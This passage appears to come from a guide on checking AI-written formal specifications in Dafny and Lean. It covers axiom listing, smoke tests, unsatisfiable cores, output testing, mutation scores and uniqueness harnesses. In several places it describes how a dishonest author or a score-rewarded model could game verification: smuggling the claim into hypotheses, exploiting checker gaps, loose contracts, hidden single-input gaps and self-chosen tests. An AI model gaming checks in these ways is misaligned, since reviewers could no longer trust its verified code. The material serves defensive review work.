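Some matches are legitimate. A program that reads files or uses the network needs some code from outside Dafny, and Henniger and colleagues include their external input and output code among the things a user must trust. The search gives the reviewer a list, ideally short, of claims to justify.

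A Lean file can compile with unfinished proofs, because `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark built from unfinished proofs in real Lean projects, therefore accepts an attempt only if the file compiles, the number of `sorry` placeholders has fallen by exactly one, and the remaining placeholders have the same goals as before. The last condition prevents a model from finishing one proof by changing the claims in the others.

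A theorem with no `sorry` in its own proof may still depend on an unfinished theorem. The command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name lists every axiom that the theorem and its dependencies use. Any axiom in the list needs an explanation unless it is one of the three that Lean's reference manual treats as standard: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

The list doesn't include assumptions that the author has written into the theorem itself. Suppose someone claims to have verified a sorting function called `mySort`:

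```
theorem sort_ok
    (h : ∀ l, Sorted (mySort l)) (l : List Nat) :
    Sorted (mySort l) := h l
```

The hypothesis `h` is the claim itself, so the proof only has to repeat it. No new axiom appears in the list, even if `mySort` returns its input unchanged. This happened in the MIP* project, where an early version of the main theorem took as input a structure called `MainFormalBridgePackage` that had the conclusion as one of its fields. The researchers later removed the structure, which left an explicit `sorry` that they still had to replace with a proof. A reviewer therefore has to read a theorem's axioms and its hypotheses, including the fields of any structure in the hypotheses.

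How much checking a proof needs beyond the axiom list depends on who wrote it. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. It recommends `lean4checker`, which runs the stored proofs through Lean's kernel again and catches some attempts to add theorems without checking them. For serious threats, it recommends Comparator, which builds the submission in a sandbox.

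*AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for checking Lean proofs in bulk, is less strict. It allows only the three standard axioms but does not recheck everything from scratch, so a file could still insert an unchecked declaration. The paper says this is rarely a problem with AI-generated proofs and that skipping the recheck makes the service much faster. That may be sensible when checking proofs in bulk from a model that is trying to do the task. But speed matters less to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a single package, and an author trying to get a bad program accepted would look for this kind of gap.

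None of these tools fully covers the last row of the table. SafeVerify, another checker for submitted Lean proofs, does not detect `implemented_by` or `extern`, and its Reservoir page suggests scanning the source for them. This gap matters more for software than for mathematics, because the user will run the compiled program.

### Asking the verifier to prove something false

A reviewer can expose the contradictory preconditions of `Book`, the seat-booking method from earlier, by making `assert false;` the first line of its body. An assertion tells Dafny to prove that a condition holds at that point. Since `false` never holds, a successful proof there means that the assumptions contradict each other. A proof of `false` further down a method can also mean that the program never reaches that line.

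Boogie (the system Dafny uses to produce its logical formulas), Why3 and Frama-C can all insert such assertions automatically. Programmers call this smoke testing.

If Dafny fails to prove `false`, the assumptions may still be contradictory. Consider this precondition on three integers:

```
  requires a > 0 && b > 0 && c > 0
  requires a*a*a + b*b*b == c*c*c
```

No input meets it, because two positive cubes never add up to a third. But this is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an automatic solver is very unlikely to prove it, so the probe would fail just as it does for a consistent contract.

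If Dafny confirms that the valid example input recommended earlier satisfies every `requires` line, the precondition is not contradictory. This shows only that the contract covers at least one input, so the example should be an ordinary one.

Henniger and colleagues require more than an example. For every function, the model must prove that each input meeting the precondition has at least one allowed output. This rules out the infeasible contracts described earlier but not vacuous ones, because if no input meets the precondition, there is nothing to prove. Verification would still expose a contradictory precondition if other verified code called the function, but not if only outside code did.

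A failed proof is also hard to interpret here. Henniger and colleagues point out that the programmer sees the same timeout whether the specification is impossible to meet, the proof is difficult, or the model is too weak. They didn't encounter this problem in the four programs they compiled, although failed proofs did reveal four mistakes in drafts of one specification.

### Finding which assumptions a proof used

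Some contradictions arise only when one piece of code calls another. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give this example, with some names changed:

```
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, x: int,
                       lo: int, hi: int): (i: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < i < hi
  ensures s[i] == x

method CallFind() {
  var s := [42, 43];
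  var i := Find(s, 47, 0, 1);
  assert s[i] == 45;
}
```

`Find` should return a position between `lo` and `hi` where `x` occurs. The programmer hasn't written it yet, so Dafny assumes its contract holds. `CallFind` passes the adjacent positions 0 and 1, so under the contract the result must be an integer greater than 0 and less than 1. No such integer exists, so Dafny can prove anything after the call, including that a list containing only 42 and 43 contains 45.

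An `assert false` at the start of `CallFind` would fail because there is no contradiction at that point, but the same line after the call would succeed. So a tool that probes for the contradiction has to try every relevant place.

Moving the positions apart would not fix the contract. With the list [42, 43, 44] and positions 0 and 2, the only possible result is 1, but the contract requires the value at that position to be 47. `Find` needs a precondition that `x` occurs between the two positions, or a way to report that it doesn't.

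Dafny can look at what each proof used, which takes less work than probing. To prove a goal, Dafny gives its solver all the assumptions together with the negation of the goal. If these can't all be true at once, the goal follows from the assumptions. The solver can also return a smaller set of these statements that conflict, called an unsatisfiable core.

For the assertion in `CallFind`, the relevant statements are:

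- i > 0, from the contract
- i < 1, from the contract
- s[i] ≠ 45, the negation of the goal

The first two conflict even without the third. If a core leaves out the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other, and Dafny can then warn that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions". The option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, added in version 4.4 and off by default, turns this warning on.

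The cores also show which other parts of a file the proofs needed. If no proof used a precondition, the contract may not need it. If no proof used a line of code, either the specification doesn't constrain that line or the program never reaches it. Tomb and Joshi call this static coverage, and Dafny's website illustrates it with a binary search whose contract requires a sorted array but has no postcondition. Dafny has to prove only that the search stays within the array, which is true whether or not the array is sorted, so it reports the sorting requirement as unnecessary and lists the `return` lines as unused. Deleting the requirement would be the wrong repair, because it appears unnecessary only while the postcondition is missing.

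Tomb and Joshi ran the coverage analysis on four Dafny codebases and got 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every proof. Such a contradiction can affect a program whose own contract is sound. Dafny's developers have since fixed this one. Smoke testing ran successfully on only one of the four codebases, where it produced 2,897 warnings and the coverage analysis produced 78.

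Dafny can miss contradictory assumptions because the solver need not return the smallest possible core. If the core includes the negated goal, Dafny gives no warning, even when the assumptions conflict without it. Dafny also gives unwanted warnings when a programmer deliberately uses proof by contradiction, though the programmer can mark those assertions to avoid them.

The analysis also increased total solving time by between 20% and 73% across the four codebases, though the median proof took at most 6% longer. When Tomb and Joshi repeated the verification five times with random variations, the analysis raised the number of failures in one codebase from 18 to 85. A reviewer should therefore run the ordinary check separately, so that a failure caused by the analysis doesn't count against the program.

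### Where the idea came from

This kind of analysis began in model checking, which tests a system against a requirement by examining every state the system can reach. Suppose the requirement is that every request eventually receives a reply. A design that never makes a request meets this requirement, but researchers call the pass vacuous because it doesn't show whether a request would receive a reply.

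In the 1990s, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa developed a way to detect such passes automatically. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes their report that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment.

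Later experience was more mixed. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which users did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. The 20% figure describes early runs on hardware, so it isn't an estimate for AI-written software contracts, but it does show that specialists made this mistake often enough to justify an automatic check.

### Weak specifications that pass

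A specification can pass all of these checks and still be weak. For example, the earlier sorting contract ignores how often each value occurs, but the approved file can still be unchanged, the proof can contain no unproved claims, and every list has an allowed output.

Static coverage may not reveal this either. Tomb and Joshi count a line as covered if at least one change to it could make verification fail. In the first version of `Abs`, which required only `y >= 0`, the line `y := 0` is covered because changing it to `y := -1` would make verification fail, even though any non-negative constant would pass.

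Breen and colleagues found a similar weakness while preparing their benchmark of 250 programming problems. A draft specification represented a set of chosen objects as a sequence but didn't forbid repeats, so a program could choose the same object twice. This flaw didn't depend on a false axiom or contradictory precondition. A model that compared the specifications with the original problem statements flagged 14 of the 250 for changes in meaning, and the researchers corrected this one by requiring the chosen objects to be distinct.

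## Testing a specification with wrong outputs and wrong programs

To look for weaknesses that those checks miss, a reviewer can test whether the specification allows wrong results. One way is to check particular outputs, both right and wrong, against the specification without using the program. Another is to change the program and run the verifier to see which of the changed versions, called mutants, still meet the specification.

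### Trying right and wrong outputs

A reviewer could test the contract of `Abs` with the input −5. The postcondition should accept only 5 as the output. The first version of the contract requires only `y >= 0`, so it accepts 5 and rejects −5, but it also accepts 6.

This is easy to work out by hand for `y >= 0` but not for a long contract. A computer can't always work it out by running the postcondition either, because a clause that begins with `forall` or `exists` may range over infinitely many values. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses the verifier instead. His tool keeps a method's contract but replaces the body with one that fixes the input and returns a chosen output. In simplified form, the test for `Abs` is:

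```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  assume {:axiom} x == -5;
  y := 6;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, which proves that the contract allows 6 as the absolute value of −5. The `assume` here only limits the check to one input, though it would be a warning sign in finished work.

Lahiri uses two measures. Let T be a set of pairs (i, o), where o is a right output for the input i. Let M be a set of pairs (i, o′), where o′ is an altered, wrong output for i. With Q(x, y) as the postcondition:

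- Q is correct on T if Q(i, o) holds for every pair in T.
- The completeness score of Q is the number of pairs in M for which Q(i, o′) is false, divided by the number of pairs in M.

A reviewer needs to check both correctness and completeness. `ensures true` accepts every output, so it is correct on every T but has a completeness score of 0. `ensures false` has a completeness score of 1 because it rejects every output, including the right ones.

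Lahiri tried this on 153 Dafny specifications, most of them written by GPT-4, and got the tool to work on 64 of them. Each had three tests, and the tool generated up to five wrong outputs per test by simple changes, such as adding a random amount to an integer or dropping an element from an array. People had already labelled the specifications wrong, weak or strong. With a few exceptions, the strong ones scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below.

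In at least three of the exceptions, the label was mistaken. One was the contract for `SharedElements`, a method that should return the values two arrays have in common. The contract requires every value in the result to occur in both arrays and forbids repeats. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should be [4, 5], but the contract also accepts [4]. People had labelled the contract strong, but it scored 0.6. Replacing an implication (`==>`) with an equivalence (`<==>`) fixes it, because every shared value must then appear in the result. Another contract, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, requires only that no difference exceed the result, so a program could return a million for any list of small numbers and still satisfy it.

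A few other specifications labelled strong failed the correctness test because the tests were wrong. For example, whoever copied the tests into Dafny gave the cube of 5 as 25. So a failed test is a reason to check the expected answer before changing the specification.

The altered outputs also need checking, because an alteration may produce another right answer. For `SharedElements`, [5, 4] and [4, 5] are both right. For this reason, Lahiri decided against a stricter test in which the verifier must prove that o is the only output the specification allows for input i. That test is useful when only one output is right, but it would penalize a specification that rightly allows several.

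Developers can also write such tests by hand. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls them spec-testing proofs, and each can cover a range of inputs instead of one. For a sorting contract, a developer might try to prove that every one-element list comes back unchanged. If the contract requires only sorted output, the proof fails, because [7] could come back as [3]. The proof may also fail because the verifier needs more help, so Goldweber and colleagues advise following up with a concrete counterexample. If the verifier can prove that the contract allows [3] for [7], the contract is weak. Using these proofs with other techniques, they found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems.

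Random generation can supply many more cases than a person would write. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* applies property-based testing, a 25-year-old technique that uses random generation, to specifications in Lean. According to its announcement, the method flagged around 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too permissive.

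### Scoring the precondition and postcondition separately

An overly strict precondition can make a good postcondition look weak. For example, the earlier version of `Abs` with `requires x >= 0` has an exact postcondition. But `x == -5` in the test above would contradict the precondition, so Dafny would accept any output. The reviewer might then try to strengthen the postcondition instead of fixing the precondition.

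*Spec-Harness* describes a tool for Java contracts that tests the two parts separately. It needs valid inputs, on which a reference program returns normally, and invalid inputs, on which that program fails. With P(x) as the precondition, it computes four scores:

| Score | Share of cases in which | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | P(i) implies Q(i, o), for right outputs o | The postcondition rejects right outputs |
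| Postcondition completeness | P(i) holds and Q(i, o′) is false, for wrong outputs o′ | The postcondition is too weak, or the precondition excludes the input |
| Precondition correctness | P(i) holds, for valid inputs i | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | P(i) is false, for invalid inputs i | The precondition is too weak |

The case-swapping method from earlier, `changeCase`, shows why the separation helps. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. Its precondition admits only characters from `A` to `z` in the computer's ordering, which leaves out characters such as `+` and `~` that the method should return unchanged. Here are five inputs with two wrong outputs each, chosen for illustration:

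| Input | Right output | Does the precondition admit the input? | Wrong outputs tried | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `b` | `B` | Yes | `C`, `b` | `b` |
| `Q` | `q` | Yes | `r`, `Q` | None |
| `[` | `[` | Yes | `]`, `A` | None |
| `+` | `+` | No | `-`, `A` | None |
| `~` | `~` | No | `!`, `A` | None |

Postcondition correctness is 5/5, because the contract doesn't rule out any right output. Postcondition completeness is 1/10 and precondition correctness is 3/5. Precondition completeness is undefined, because the method doesn't fail on any character. The author therefore has to strengthen the postcondition and weaken the precondition, which a single overall score would not show.

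Verifiers can also fail to settle a test. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the solver may have to consider every possible divisor up to 96. Lahiri's tool counts a failed proof for a wrong output as a rejection. He tests completeness only after the verifier has accepted the right outputs, and assumes that a similar proof would have worked for the wrong ones if the specification allowed them. *Spec-Harness* avoids this assumption by having the verifier try to prove the condition true and, separately, false. If neither proof succeeds, the tool ignores the case.

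Agarwal and colleagues instruct the model to write a specification and fill in four proof functions that help Verus settle the symbolic tests. Simple specifications may need little or no help, but the instructions warn that stronger or more complex ones may need more detailed proofs. A low score can therefore reflect a missing proof hint, so the reviewer should find out which tests failed and why.

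*Spec-Harness* reports scores for almost 15,000 Java contracts that had already passed a verifier. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The model wrote no postcondition in 22.7% of cases, and in most of those it returned the program without any contract.

These figures include contracts from Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use AI. Houdini starts with many candidate clauses and deletes any that the verifier can refute. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones stay in the contract. Among Houdini's accepted contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7% excluded every valid input. In one benchmark, Houdini's contracts passed the verifier on 94% of the methods, but only 2% of the methods got a contract that scored at least three-quarters on both postcondition measures.

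Five of the six language models in that experiment date from early 2025 or before. A smaller experiment in the same paper used the coding agent Codex with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On a benchmark of 120 methods, 88% of its contracts passed the verifier and 60% scored at least three-quarters on both postcondition measures. When Codex could run the scoring tool while it worked, the share scoring at least three-quarters on both rose to 75%, and the share passing the verifier stayed the same. On another 120 methods, access to the tool raised the share scoring at least three-quarters on both from 25% to 41%. The final scores came from tests the agent had not used for feedback, so the gain was not just a better fit to the feedback tests.

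Contracts that score better can be harder to prove. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote more contracts that met the threshold on the first benchmark, but the share that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%. A stronger postcondition takes more work to prove, and the agents were limited to ten tool calls per task.

### Trying wrong programs

Testing with mutants starts from a program that the verifier accepts. A person or tool changes the program to make a mutant, leaves the specification unchanged, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier rejects the mutant, the specification has probably ruled out the change. One allowed input that produces a forbidden output is enough for a rejection. If the verifier accepts the mutant, the mutant survives, and someone has to decide whether it is wrong. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the verifier rejects.

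The table lists a correct sorting program and four wrong versions of it. The second column shows each program's result for [0, 2, 0]. The correct result is [0, 0, 2].

| Mutant | Result for [0, 2, 0] | "Sorted" | "Sorted, same set of values" | "Sorted, same values equally often" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | [0, 2, 0] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Returns all zeros | [0, 0, 0] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
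| Sorts in descending order | [2, 0, 0] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Sorts, but replaces one copy of a repeated value with another copy of the largest | [0, 2, 2] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Mutation score** | | **2/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

The last mutant, which sorts correctly whenever no value repeats, is the most useful because it separates the two stronger specifications. Both specifications would get a perfect score on the other three mutants.

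With this method, the reviewer doesn't need to know any right outputs in advance and only has to judge the survivors, though that can take a long time.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs. Thirty of them, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, come from mutation tools for other languages. The other ten, which include swapping two arguments and using the wrong variable, come from a study of fixes in public Dafny projects. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs.

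On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants, excluding those that didn't compile or timed out. That average gives a short program as much weight as a long one. Pooling all the mutants that Dafny accepted or rejected gives a lower figure of about 72%.

There were 30,459 survivors, of which 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen files. It took one person eight hours:

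- 77 exposed a weakness in a specification.
- 157 behaved exactly like the original program.
- 50 remained unclear.

The 77 useful survivors came from only five weak specifications. One was for a method that inserts a value into a binary search tree. It required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a program could pass by returning the old tree. Another, for the sum of two numbers' common divisors, required only that the result be at least as large as every common divisor.

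A third was the contract of `SharedElements`, where Lahiri had found the same fault by altering outputs. Only two mutants of that program exposed it. A reviewer who looks at the score and ignores a couple of survivors could easily miss such a weakness.

At the same pace, checking all 11,035 surviving mutants would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to test each new component as they write it, which would produce fewer mutants at a time. When an AI agent delivers thousands of lines at once, a reviewer might start with the survivors in the most important functions.

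Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification instead of the program, looking for stricter versions that the program still meets. Suppose a booking method computes `left` as `seats - group`, but its contract requires only `left <= seats - group`. If a tool changes `<=` to `==`, the program still verifies. The original contract was therefore looser than the program, and a person can decide whether returning too few seats would be acceptable. Specifications are usually shorter than programs, and a tool can discard many changes that don't make them stricter, so a person has less to examine.

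This works well when the program is right and the specification is loose, but it can miss the case in which both are wrong. Suppose a bad sorting program turns [0, 2, 0] into [0, 2, 2], and its contract requires only that the output be sorted and contain the same set of values. A stricter contract, requiring each value to appear as often in the output as in the input, would expose the problem. But the bad program doesn't meet that contract, so the tool discards the change that the reviewer needs to see. An author trying to get a bad program accepted could deliberately pair it with a loose contract like this one.

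Mutation doesn't always require a verifier. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) inserts postconditions into Python and Java programs as checks that run with the program's tests, and counts a mutant as rejected if one of those checks fails. The benchmark has 420 methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if it accepts the original method and rejects every mutant. GPT-5 wrote a correct set in 48% of attempts and a complete one in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets more often (63%) but complete ones less often (21%). These are 2025 models, so the percentages may be out of date, but they show that a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other.

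### What distorts a mutation score

Even a perfect specification may not reach 100%. In `Smallest`, for example, changing `if s[seen] < m` to `if s[seen] <= m` has no effect on the result, because when the two values are equal, the program replaces `m` with the same number. This is an equivalent mutant, and any specification that accepts the original program should accept it. More than half the survivors that Amaral and colleagues examined were equivalent mutants.

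A mutant can also behave differently from the original program and still be right. For example, a search may return the last matching position instead of the first when the user would accept either. Accepting this mutant lowers the specification's mutation score, but the specification doesn't need changing.

Scores can be too high as well, because a verifier may reject a mutant for reasons that have nothing to do with the postcondition. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduce FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs. They measure completeness as the share of program mutants for which verification fails. When *Spec-Harness* applied this measure to `changeCase`, with 33 mutants, the results were:

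| Contract | Score | Mutants rejected (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0.09 | 3 |
| The model's contract | 0.36 | 12 |
| The model's contract without its precondition | 0.39 | 13 |
| An exact postcondition for every case | 0.94 | 31 |

The score for `ensures true` should be 0, but it is 0.09 because OpenJML couldn't prove a range check in the changed code. The same kind of failure explains the small gain from removing the bad precondition. The exact contract scores 0.94 because the two mutants it doesn't reject behave just like the original.

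This happened with other contracts too. In a sample of 55, only 27% of the rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other failures in the changed code. The score still agreed fairly well with people's ranking of the contracts, but it was a poor guide to what needed fixing.

Invariants can raise the score in a similar way. If `Smallest` loses its second `ensures` line, a mutant that stores `s[seen] - 1` instead of `s[seen]` meets the weaker contract. Dafny still rejects the mutant, because the last invariant requires `m` to equal one of the elements seen so far. If the reviewer deletes that invariant too, the mutant verifies. Someone who rewrites the loop later can remove the invariant without changing the contract.

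A reviewer can detect both problems by replacing the postcondition with `ensures true`, leaving the invariants in place, and rerunning the same mutants. Any mutant that still fails does so for some reason other than the postcondition, so it should not count as evidence that the postcondition is strong.

An average score also depends on which specifications it includes. In the results of Le-Cong and colleagues, CodeLlama-34B has a completeness score of 100%, but only 0.1% of its specifications passed the verifier, or about one for 700 programs. Their measure excludes specifications that fail to verify, so a model can get a perfect average by succeeding once on an easy program.

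Le-Cong and colleagues had people judge whether 20 specifications were complete, then compared the specifications' mutation scores. The eight judged complete averaged 0.91, and the twelve judged incomplete averaged 0.77. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.8 should therefore not assume that the specification covers everything important.

### Mutants from a single source

Different ways of making mutants tend to produce different mistakes. Zhang and Zhai made some of their mutants with fixed rules, such as replacing a return value or changing a condition. They made the others by removing a line and having a language model write a faulty replacement. They then took the sets of postconditions that rejected every mutant from one source and tested them on the mutants from the other.

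The false discovery rate is the share of seemingly complete sets that missed at least one of the new mutants. It was 20.6% in one group of Python tasks when the first test used only mutants from the language model, and 20.3% in one group of Java tasks when the first test used only rule-based mutants. Group averages ranged from 7.0% to 31.4%, though a few weak models with very high rates raised the top figure. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates were between 11% and 25% when the first test used only rule-based mutants.

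Making more mutants in the same way may not help much. When the researchers randomly removed half of the language model's mutants, the share of complete postconditions changed very little, but removing all of them raised Claude's share from 21% to 29%. A reviewer with limited time would do better to add a second source of mutants than to double the number from the first.

The results from Dafny support the same conclusion. In the study by Amaral and colleagues, the specifications failed to catch 31% of the mutants based on fixes in Dafny projects, which imitate mistakes that Dafny programmers make, compared with 24% of the mutants based on other languages' tools.

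Filtering can remove useful mutants. Zhang and Zhai kept a mutant only if it failed the project's existing tests. This removes equivalent mutants without manual inspection, but it also discards mutants that are wrong only on inputs the tests don't cover, and the postcondition may not cover those inputs either.

### Gaps on rare inputs

A contract can have a high mutation score and still cover almost none of the possible inputs. This one fixes the absolute value of only two numbers:

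```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures x == -5 ==> y == 5
  ensures x == 3 ==> y == 3
{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

Ten small changes to the body give these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace `<` with `>` | Rejected |
| Replace the condition with `true` | Rejected |
| Replace the condition with `false` | Rejected |
| Assign `x` in the first branch | Rejected |
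| Assign `0` in the first branch | Rejected |
| Assign `-x` in the second branch | Rejected |
| Assign `0` in the second branch | Rejected |
| Replace `<` with `<=` | Accepted, equivalent |
| Replace `x < 0` with `x < 1` | Accepted, equivalent |
| Replace `x < 0` with `x < -1` | Accepted, wrong for −1 |

Without the two equivalent mutants, eight remain, and the contract rejects seven of them, or 88%. That is higher than the average in the Dafny study, even though the contract restricts the output for only two integer inputs, −5 and 3.

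The score is high because most small changes make a program wrong on many inputs, and the verifier rejects a mutant if the contract forbids its output on even one of those inputs. A mutant reveals a gap in the contract only if the contract allows all its wrong outputs, and a tool that makes random changes may never produce such a mutant.

Testing particular outputs has a different weakness, because it reveals a gap only if someone tries an input that falls in it. A reviewer who tests this contract with −5 and 3 will see it reject every wrong output, but testing it with 8 reveals the gap. Daikon, a tool that infers contracts from program runs, produces similar ones. According to *Spec-Harness*, a typical Daikon postcondition for absolute value required the result to be one of three observed outputs if the input was one of three observed values.

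### Who chose the tests and mutants

A good result is weaker evidence when the specification's author also chose the tests. Someone who forgot about repeated values when writing a sorting contract may forget them again when picking the inputs. An author rewarded for high scores can learn to satisfy the usual tests without covering other cases, and one trying to get a bad program accepted can choose inputs on which the contract is strict.

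The correct outputs also need a separate source. *Spec-Harness* gets them by running a reference program, which is reasonable when people have already checked that program. If the only program available is the one under review, its mistakes become the expected outputs. For the earlier `IsLeap` method, the expected output for the year 2000 would be `false`, and the faulty specification would pass.

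It helps to choose the tests after the author has submitted the specification and to keep them private. If the author is an agent that needs feedback while it works, the reviewer can give it one set of tests and save another for the final decision. The author then can't fit the specification to the final tests, but those tests may still miss some gaps.

A deliberately hidden gap can be too small for random testing to find. Suppose a contract is exact except for one 64-bit integer input, for which it allows any output. A million random inputs would have less than one chance in ten trillion of including it. Reading the contract could be much more effective, since it must contain some condition that treats that integer differently, perhaps inside a helper function. A reviewer can look for such conditions and test inputs on both sides of each one.

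The request is another good source of wrong programs. For each thing the user cares about, the reviewer can write a mutant that gets only that thing wrong. For sorting, one mutant could lose a repeated value, another could add a value that wasn't in the input, and a third could fail only on long lists. Any mutant that satisfies the contract shows that the contract leaves out something the user asked for.

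## Proving that a specification allows only one output

A reviewer can use the verifier to prove that a specification is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output for every admissible input. Because the proof has to cover every input, it rules out gaps that random tests can miss, such as one that affects a single input. Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to do this. If the proof fails, the tool looks for evidence that the specification is weak.

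### Calling the method twice

With P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, the statement to prove is:

- for every input x that satisfies P, and for all outputs y and z, if Q(x, y) and Q(x, z) both hold, then y = z.

To put this to Dafny, DafnyCert writes an extra method, called a harness, that calls the method under review twice with the same input. A simplified harness for `Smallest` looks like this:

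```
method CheckSmallest(s: array<int>) returns (a: int, b: int)
  requires s.Length > 0
  ensures a == b
{
  a := Smallest(s);
  b := Smallest(s);
}
```

This proof can fail even though running the same code twice on the same input gives the same result, because when one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's contract and ignores its body. Here the contract guarantees only that `a` and `b` are each one of the elements and no larger than any element. Since `b` is an element, `a <= b`, and since `a` is an element, `b <= a`. So `a` and `b` are equal, and the contract is strong.

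Without the second `ensures` line of `Smallest`, Dafny can assume only that `a` and `b` are no larger than any element. On [4, 7], `a` could be 4 and `b` could be 3, so the proof fails.

If a method changes its input, the first call could affect what the second one receives. DafnyCert therefore gives each call its own copy of the data and compares the changed data as well as the returned values.

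The harness proves that the contract allows at most one output. The contract also allows at least one, because Dafny has already proved that the program finishes with an allowed output on every admissible input. The harness would also pass if the precondition were contradictory, so DafnyCert adds `assert false` at the end and rejects the result if Dafny can prove it. Since this check can miss some contradictions, Silva and colleagues have to assume that at least one input is admissible. A reviewer who has an example of an admissible input doesn't need that assumption.

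The harness fails for the earlier `Abs` contract, which fixed the output only for −5 and 3, because that contract lets `a` and `b` differ for 8. It would also fail for a contract that is exact except that it leaves the output open for one 64-bit integer. To get a bad program accepted, an author would have to put the wrong answer for that integer into the contract or exclude the integer in the precondition, and a reader could find either.

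### When the proof fails

A proof can fail even when the specification is strong. One of Silva and colleagues' examples, `addPairwise`, adds each number in a list to the next one. Its contract is strong because it fixes the length of the result and every element in it. Dafny rejects the harness at first because it doesn't automatically prove that two sequences with the same length and the same elements are equal. The proof succeeds after a few assertions are added.

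DafnyCert's harness is based on a check by Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark of programming problems for which models wrote Dafny programs and specifications. Their check calls the method only once and compares the result with an arbitrary value that the contract allows. They illustrate it with a method for the larger of two integers, whose contract requires only that the result be at least as large as `a`. With some names changed, the check is:

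```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var other: int := *;
  assume other >= a;
  var m := Max(a, b);
  assert other == m;
}
```

The `*` stands for any integer. For the inputs 3 and 8, `other` could be 5 while `m` is 8, so the assertion fails, as it should.

The two checks have the same logical content, but the one-call version has to restate facts that Dafny supplies automatically for a value returned by a call, and it omits some of them. For example, `SquareArrayElements` returns an array containing the square of each input element. Its contract is strong, but the one-call proof fails. Dafny can't establish that the arbitrary array existed in memory before the call, so it can't assume that the call left the array unchanged, and it loses the facts about the array's contents. Adding the assumption that the array already existed would fix the proof.

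The two-call harness avoids this problem and has no `assume` statements for a reviewer to justify. It automatically proved 515 of 587 strong specifications to be strong, while the one-call check proved 453.

Zeng and colleagues tend to treat a failure as a fault in the specification, but at least one of their examples looks like a false alarm. They call the contract of `SwapFirstAndLast` ambiguous because it doesn't require the array to keep its length. A Dafny array can't change length, so the clause they added rules nothing out. The failure probably came from how the check represents the changed array. They report that only 61% of the specifications in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench, two older benchmarks, passed the check. These figures are best read as lower bounds on the share of strong specifications.

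The two-call check also works outside Dafny. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *SpecAgent* on the return values of C functions. If the proof fails, their system passes the failure and any counterexample from the verifier to an AI agent, which decides whether the contract needs strengthening. They treat the failure as evidence that the contract is too weak and don't look for a second program to confirm it.

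Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that even simple proofs about specifications in Lean were too resource-intensive. They instead test for uniqueness by using the random generation described earlier to look for a second output that the postcondition accepts. These tests, together with tests of whether the specification accepts the right cases, exposed 13 faulty specifications in the VERINA benchmark in nine minutes. Using an AI prover to compare VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours and brought the total to 16. The tests can find weak specifications quickly, but they can't prove that a specification is strong.

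### A second program that meets the same contract

DafnyCert proves that a specification is weak by producing a second program and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. If Dafny has verified both programs against the same specification, the specification must allow both outputs.

`AddMinimumRungs`, a method from VeriEquivBench, should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. If the only rung is at height 3 and the longest step is 1, the answer is 2, because the ladder needs new rungs at heights 1 and 2. VeriEquivBench labels its contract strong. With the parameters renamed, the contract and DafnyCert's second program are:

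```
method AddMinimumRungs(heights: array<int>, step: int)
    returns (n: int)
  requires heights.Length >= 1 && step >= 1
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < heights.Length ==> heights[i] >= 1
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < heights.Length
             ==> heights[i] < heights[j]
  ensures n >= 0
{
  n := 0;
}
```

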